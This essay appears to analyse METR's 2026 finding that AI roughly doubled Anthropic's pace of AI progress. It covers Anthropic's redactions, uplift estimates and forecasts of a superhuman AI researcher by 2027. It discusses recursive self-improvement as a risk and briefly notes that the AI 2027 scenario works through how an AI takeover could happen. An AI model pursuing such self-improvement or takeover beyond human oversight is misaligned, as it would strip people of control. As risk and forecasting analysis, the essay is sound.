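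The AI that produces this speed-up still works mostly under human direction. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. Anthropic had similarly written in its essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing which goals to pursue. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its own research and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, which implies that people lead it now.

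METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, such as a shortage of computing power or data, and found no obvious bottleneck.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

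This makes the public case weaker than the one METR saw, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the AECI is only the part of a stronger case that METR was allowed to publish. That is a fair reading, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also mention disagreements within METR's team. The redacted evidence therefore probably supports a doubling but doesn't prove it.

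METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Anthropic's public estimates were lower than METR's, at least until the autumn. In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report published with the model) that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the pace of progress. In August, it wrote in a public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could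 plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The report's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could just as well have taken it to mean a factor of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

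People who could see only public models had good reason to expect a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's unreleased models to the AECI data raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single large improvement and that the underlying pace had not changed.

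### From eight times the code to faster progress

Anthropic had already published a much larger number. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff added eight times as much code to a shared codebase per person per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. The multiple had been 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic warned that eight was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality.

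METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represents, in terms of labour uplift. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything, including thinking, reading and meetings, to get as much done without AI. A tenfold uplift means more output than ten times as many researchers would usually produce, because ten people working in parallel rarely get ten times as much done as one.

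Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a product of code and other work, each weighted by the share of time it took before AI. If researchers spent half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then

labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

With an exponent of one half, eight times as much code is worth less than three times as much research. That exponent is a guess, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable.

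The model also assumes that researchers can substitute code for other work to a moderate degree. Kwa varied this assumption and found that the uplift hardly changed. If code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would spend most of their time thinking, and AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times the code in the remaining hours. That frees up so much time that the uplift is still 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so AI need only have made coding about four times faster, and the uplift is 3.07.

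Kwa concludes that the rest of the job can't be a strict bottleneck on code output. If every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, output could at most have doubled, however fast AI wrote the code. It actually rose eightfold.

Kwa's conclusion assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly, so if they write far more code, it must be worth writing. But they may write it because it has become fun, or because it now takes so little effort that nobody asks whether they need it. He says that people at METR now generate plenty of code they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Someone who thinks most of Anthropic's extra code is like this can accept his equations but reject his result.

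AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, the ten who could be compared wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with so few developers the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Kwa combined this with the assumption that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and estimated an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

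He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models don't seem to be much wordier. So most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 must have some other cause. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding help alone is about 2.5. If AI also helped with other work, even a 1.3-fold gain there would raise the simple model's estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

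A labour uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by less than 2.8 times, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI help doesn't give them more chips. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. By this formula, 2.8 times the labour with the same chips makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

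Faster research also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) therefore argues that software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double through software alone. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The table shows how the eightfold figure changes at each step. Its last row applies Cotra's assumption to the research speed-up that Kwa calculated.

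| Quantity, second quarter of 2026 | Multiple | Why it is lower than the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 | |
| Labour uplift from help with coding | 2.8 | Coding was only half of the job |
| Speed of software research | 1.8 | Experiments also need chips |
| Overall progress in AI capability | 1.4 to 1.5 | Growth in training compute has not sped up |

All four numbers could describe the same company in the same month, but a headline could call any of them "the AI speed-up".

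### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra takes the steps in reverse, starting from METR's estimate. If overall progress has doubled, software has to improve roughly two to three times as fast, allowing for some uncertainty about AI's share. Cotra treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times.

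The uplift may have to be even higher by now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the human workforce is growing only at about its old rate. AI has to contribute more every month just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that the uplift reaches about ten after several months. She compares it to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside.

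Cotra's figure of ten is hard to reconcile with Kwa's 2.5. Some of the gap comes from timing, since Kwa's figure is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn, and Anthropic's staff got better models in between. Kwa also counted only help with coding. Another part of the gap may come from METR's remaining 20%, the acceleration that AI did not cause. If AI alone multiplies progress by 1.7, the first steps of Cotra's calculation give an uplift of about four to six.

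The remaining possibility is that the true acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same steps require an uplift of 2.1 to 2.6, which is close to what Kwa found. His analysis therefore fits the low end of METR's range better than the middle. But it relies on a single metric and leaves out most of what researchers do, so it isn't strong evidence against a doubling.

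The labour uplift also affects whether the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% more research productivity per index point relied on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. Using Kwa's 2.5-fold gain instead lowers that figure to about 6%. The returns to research would then have to be about 2.7, rather than 1.8, for acceleration to sustain itself.

### When people estimate their own speed-up

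Asking people how much AI helps them is an easier way to estimate the labour uplift, but their answers can be wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which developers did tasks from open-source software projects either with or without AI, and compared how long they took. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they were about 20% slower with it on average.

That trial doesn't show that AI slows developers down today, because the models were much weaker and some of the developers had little experience with AI tools. METR has been unable to repeat it in the same form because, according to Kwa, AI now helps so much that developers don't want to work without it. The trial is still relevant because developers who had just done the tasks were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

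Since then METR has had to rely more on surveys. In the spring of 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median worker estimated that AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question (METR, 2026). Gains in speed usually overstate gains in value, because people also use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. METR suspects that the estimates are too high, partly because its own staff gave lower ones than other groups did.

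Looking back, the respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial in which AI actually slowed developers down. The two studies covered different people doing different work, so the results don't contradict each other, but the similarity is a reason to treat the newer estimates with some caution.

The figures from Anthropic's own staff are higher. In March 2026 the median employee in a company survey reported a fourfold gain in output, and by the autumn, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about twelvefold. Cotra finds this surprisingly consistent with the tenfold uplift she calculated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having all its technical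 staff work four times as fast without it. The post judges this very unlikely. Employees may well have meant something weaker, such as producing four times as many documents and programs.

Surveys can also err in the other direction. In February, Anthropic used one to help argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. None of these surveys is precise enough to distinguish a twofold uplift from a tenfold one with any confidence, so the AECI estimate matters a lot despite its wide range.

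### Longer tasks, and fewer good tests

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published results for publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year at that rate. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best model of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour on the tasks used then. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

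These results support the finding that capability is growing fast, and they don't depend on Anthropic's data or permission. But they can't show how much of the growth comes from AI doing research, because time horizons could have grown just as quickly if people had made every improvement themselves.

A long time horizon also doesn't translate directly into automated research. The increase from one hour to 27 hours is nearly five doublings. If each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work, as Tadepalli estimates, AI could now do about 99% of the research work that still required people in March 2025. But after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Time horizons are measured on tasks with clear specifications and checkable answers, which are probably a poor sample of what researchers do.

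Time horizons have also become hard to measure. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, and it has been running out of the second kind. Earlier in the year, Understanding AI noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was very noisy. The new tasks help, but at the current rate, models will soon be able to do tasks that take a person a week.

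### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The AECI has the same problem. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum. A saturated benchmark can't show how much better a newer model is, so the AECI result depends on the few tests that are still hard. This could make progress look slower than it is, or faster if those tests happen to suit the newest models.

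A more serious doubt is about the kind of work benchmarks contain. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or another model can grade. These are also the easiest tasks to train models on with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for correct answers. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024, and it also warned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. If so, Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at passing tests while their judgment about research improves at the old pace. The loop needs that judgment for choosing experiments, the part of the job in which Claude is still weak.

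METR also considers that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Epoch AI's result is some evidence against this, since METR's baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, covers much of the period when reasoning models were already speeding up progress across the industry. Anthropic in particular could still have had a slow start. METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, including that Anthropic may be closer to automating its research than the figures suggest.

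Anthropic was also planning to list its shares later in November, in what could be the largest stock market launch ever. A company selling shares may benefit if investors believe its technology is advancing quickly. But METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR's estimate was also higher than what Anthropic had said in public. A finding of rapid acceleration strengthens the case for regulation too, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September. I don't see a simple commercial motive that would explain all of this.

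Anthropic did influence which data METR saw and which it could publish. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

Revenue could be a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it is easy to misread. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Its growth would have sped up even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had changed its pace, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold, was becoming a larger part of the total.

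The AECI data also don't settle the shape of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. METR's evidence counts against a single jump at Mythos's arrival followed by growth at the old pace, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. Some of the data points may not be independent. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them, a gap of about three weeks of progress at METR's trend of 29 points a year, so dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models.

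The shape matters because an intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating. If the loop is compounding, the pace should rise with each new model. If Mythos instead brought a large one-time gain and a moderately faster pace, Anthropic could be in the middle of a growth spurt that levels off. One year of scores from a few models is too little to tell which is happening.

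## From a measured speed-up to a date: the forecasts for 2027 and their critics

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project used it to bring its forecasts forward by at least a year. In the update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone substantially and deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the team's earliest, had given the SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

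They wrote the update quickly because they thought it was urgent. They warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. Many things influenced them, but METR's report mattered most.

### Turning "twice as fast" into 1.7

The forecasters need to know how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because that part should grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR's 1.9 for the capabilities index is an acceleration of 0.9, and METR attributed about 80% of that to AI, so

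AI-driven speed-up = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

If the causes multiply rather than add, METR's rounder figure of a doubling gives 2^0.8, or 1.74, so both calculations come to about 1.7. With an AI share of 50% instead of 80%, the first calculation gives 1.45.

In the AI Futures Model, AI speeds up progress more as its skills improve, so a measured speed-up shows roughly how far a company has progressed toward automation. The date of the SAR then depends on how quickly the company makes the remaining progress. By this measure, Anthropic is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the team's April 2025 scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

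### Six routes to a date

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated to the SAR in six ways.

| Method | Main assumption | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgment about research keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of their uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks as it has so far | Late 2027 |
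| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The existing model is right, and AI now speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 (median) |

The research taste method is a simplified version of the full model. It extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line and assumes that AI does not speed up research any further. It still reaches the SAR in 2027 because the recent pace is far above the historical one. The date is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's settings.

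The labour uplift method uses what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. In August, Lifland and colleagues had introduced a similar method for coding. They subtract one from the uplift, because an uplift of one means that AI doesn't help, and measure how fast the remainder doubles. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March and a twelvefold gain in October, so the remainder rose from 3 to 11. It therefore doubled a little faster than every four months, although the two figures come from different kinds of survey. The forecasters think that growth may be faster than exponential, which would make the date earlier, and that the staff's estimates may be too high, which would make it later.

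Anthropic published a graph of how much of its research Claude does and how independently. It shows that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, a rise that Patel (2026) highlights in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the same data that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of 2027. The extrapolation is weakest near full automation, since the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

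The fourth method starts from the observation that uplift has recently grown much faster than the index. Each index point must therefore correspond to more uplift than it used to. If the staff's estimates are right, extending that trend gives December 2027. If AI automated almost nothing a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since, the trend is steeper and gives July.

Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes a software explosion, so it can't be evidence that one will happen.

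The last method uses the full AI Futures Model. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. In those, the median arrival date for the SAR was February 2027. This is earlier than the research taste method's estimate, partly because AI keeps speeding up research in these simulations and usually starts from a higher level. In the median simulation, AI already matched a median human researcher's taste in September. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because in most simulations that reached 1.7 by November, the speed-up had grown faster than that since May.

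Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on about one year of data from Anthropic, and several use the same speed-up. If Anthropic's figures are unusual or too high, most of the dates are too early.

### What the model got wrong

The forecasters last updated their model in August. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Either the model was wrong, METR's estimate is too high, or something unlikely happened.

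The filtered model rests on the third view. It keeps the old model and treats 1.7 as an exact reading, so its forecast comes from the few simulations with the most extreme settings. If the model's structure is wrong, those simulations may match the present for the wrong reasons. Also, at the low end of METR's range, AI's part of the speed-up would be only about 1.2, in line with what Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year. Anyone who still partly trusts the old model should expect dates between its forecasts and the filtered ones. The forecasters seem to have done something like this, since they say only that the SAR is likely in 2027, not that it is likely by February.

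They also looked for the mistake in the model, but the analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations is that AI already does nearly all of the coding. In that case, Anthropic would be near the end of the model's first stage, and research taste would be most of what remains before the SAR.

### Is the AI-driven speed-up really 1.7?

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that AI may have caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

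METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. Tadepalli applied Greenblatt's model of research and found that if experimental computing had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else. Tadepalli thinks above-trend growth in experimental computing is extremely likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He expects it to have mattered about as much as AI did, in which case each would account for a factor of about 1.4.

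This is a good objection because it explains the faster progress without disputing it. But METR saw internal data that Tadepalli did not, and METR's 80% figure may already account for some extra computing power.

Tadepalli also disputes the size of the labour uplift. The twelvefold figure for October came from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reacted to a message with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Tadepalli's explainer used a lower figure, sevenfold, which was enough to produce an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6, but he now finds even sevenfold implausible. By Greenblatt's formula, it would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing power, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its AI, and Tadepalli suspects that the researchers would disagree.

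When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, losing 30% of the computing power slows research to 0.7^0.45, or about 85% of its previous speed. Labour has to be about 1.3 times as productive to make up for that. Tadepalli calculates that this productivity gain would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

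He expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out what older models already contributed. That omission matters less than it may seem, because METR also measured acceleration against a period when researchers already used AI. A more serious limitation is that the answers come from OpenAI, and Anthropic may get more out of its models. Still, asking people what they would give up is probably more informative than asking how many times faster they feel.

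Tadepalli's last piece of evidence about AI's role is Google DeepMind's recovery. Six months ago, DeepMind's best public model was far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and he had assumed that those companies' better internal models would keep them ahead. Then DeepMind released Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, which did very well on benchmarks. If help from AI decided who leads, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli grants that its unreleased models may still be behind. DeepMind could also have caught up by using more chips or better ideas, so its recovery is only mild evidence against a large AI-driven speed-up.

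### From AI research to everything else

The forecast for TED-AI also implies how long the fast phase lasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the SAR arrives in 2027 and a 35% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. TED-AI would then follow by the end of 2027 in half the cases where the SAR arrives that year. At the top of the team's range, it would follow in nearly all of them.

METR's report barely covers this step, because it was about the automation of AI research. Tadepalli points out that many people who expect superintelligence to take decades already accept that AI research may soon be automated. They doubt that an automated researcher could quickly get the data it needs in other fields. Someone with that view could accept all of METR's findings without changing when they expect superintelligence.

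Davidson separates the same two questions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a strong update towards AI research being automated soon, but only a moderate one towards an explosion afterwards. He splits the feedback loop into three links:

- **From capability to labour.** Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the index, and he had expected much less extra research labour from a gain of that size. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before.
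- **From labour to total research effort.** Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't show whether a shortage of computing power would cap the speed-up later, at several times today's pace. He makes only a slight update.
- **From effort to capability.** Non-AI factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, which suggests that the same effort now produces more progress. He makes a small update here too.

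Davidson thinks people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should instead raise their estimate of the third link, because something must have made progress faster. This doesn't follow if hiring or the growth of computing power for experiments also sped up, which is the explanation Tadepalli prefers. He can therefore accept the doubling without concluding that any link in the loop is stronger. Davidson thinks whether progress accelerates after automation "could still go either way" and describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

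### Who expects what, and when

In an interview published by Patel (2026), Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave one of the highest short-term estimates. He sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning systems much better than people at almost everything, within a year on the current trajectory if developers don't slow down.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, says that earlier this year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. Today's AI is very good at persistently trying ideas and combining known ones when it can check the result. He thinks this is worth even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works, while mathematicians want to understand. Patel now thinks AI as good as the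 best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months.

Kokotajlo debated the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. During the debate he said 10–20% over the next three years, a slightly lower chance for a longer period. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

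Erdil's employer also has two well-known optimists, its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years. Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

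| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | In 2027 | Likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | No collective slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | By November 2027 | About 1 in 3 | Developers do not slow down |
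| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65% | None given |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any expert, through an explosion | Before 2029 | Over 50% | No substantial slowdown |
| Erdil | AI better than any expert, through an explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% | None given |
| Hassabis | AGI | About 2028 or 2029 | None given | None given |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None given | None given |

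Some of these people disagree less than you would think from their numbers. Christiano's one in three is just below the AI Futures range, but his milestone is harder and he allows slightly less time for it. Legg and Hassabis may not disagree at all, because Legg's milestone is minimal, whereas Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis's proposed test is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures team do mean the same thing by an SAR, but their estimates differ only slightly, on either side of 50%.

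Erdil and Kokotajlo really do disagree, because they are forecasting the same milestone over the same period. Erdil traces the disagreement to whether AI could keep improving its own software by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give that a high probability. They agreed that the world needs a plan either way and that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, although going from 20% to 50% quadruples the odds.

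### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote the scenario because hardly anyone had worked through, in plausible detail, how an AI takeover would happen. The scenario therefore contains many specific predictions. In February the team scored its predictions for 2025 by comparing how far each quantity had moved with how far the team had predicted it would move.

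Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised that estimate to about 75%. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule, including those about coding agents that work more like employees and personal assistants that few people use.

The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the team's model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team published, which contained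 an error.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. The team also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, the same team estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform humans at virtually all mental work before 2028.

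In February, the speed-up of research was among the measures lagging behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November, it was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown that fast, but estimates of it have also needed large corrections, and the new forecasts depend on this measure more than on any other in the scorecard.

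### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Most of the scenario's authors originally thought its main events were most likely to happen in 2027 or 2028. Progress in 2025 fell short of the scenario. That August, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not by much. He had earlier considered it possible that models would reach eight-hour time horizons by then, and they hadn't. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder, a milestone well short of the SAR, was late 2029.

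In April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

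Going from a time horizon of one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. On a straight-line projection with a doubling every four months, lowering the requirement from three years to one therefore brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total shift. That change rested on one person's impression of one model. Nobody has seen an automated coder, so there is no data on the time horizon it would need, and forecasters have to guess.

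The forecasts moved by a year or more twice in 2026. Revising a forecast on new evidence is not a fault in itself, but changes of this size suggest that the true uncertainty is at least as large. Mowshowitz explains that when progress compounds, small changes in how fast it accelerates can move the date a long way. He also thinks the November revisions came late, since companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, but he now worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

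### Forecasters who were too slow

The AI Futures team has probably predicted AI progress better than most forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described.

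Todd, like many AI researchers, greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030, but it scored 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, but it solved one in September 2026.

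Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years slipped in the same proportion, it would become two to nine years.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. By September, it had settled five high-profile predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was among those that failed. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a tiny sample, but the two results are compatible. People who extended measurable trends were mostly too cautious, while famous people who set a date for a dramatic milestone were mostly too early. The forecast of an SAR in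 2027 uses measurable trends to set a date for a dramatic milestone, so it isn't clear which record applies.

Even a trend forecast can be judged wrong too soon. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she was calling her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, METR's best figure for public models was 27 hours. METR's tasks were harder than the ones she had in mind, so her forecast was probably still too low, but by much less than it had seemed in March.

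### How much depends on one report

Without METR's estimate, the filtered model has nothing to filter on, and the forecasters lose much of their reason to think that the pace has changed. They could still extrapolate from automation levels, because Anthropic published that graph itself, and from staff estimates, although those came from an emoji poll and may be unreliable. These two extrapolations give late 2027 and mid-2028, so the SAR would still look close, but a confident forecast for 2027 would be much harder to defend.

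There was another warning besides METR's. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated about six weeks earlier that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times. That estimate also came from Anthropic.

METR published a list of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing, but not what that evidence shows. They also can't check METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. If AI's share were 50% and the total speed-up were 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.15. That is at the bottom of the range Greenblatt had expected before the report, so there would be little reason to move the date.

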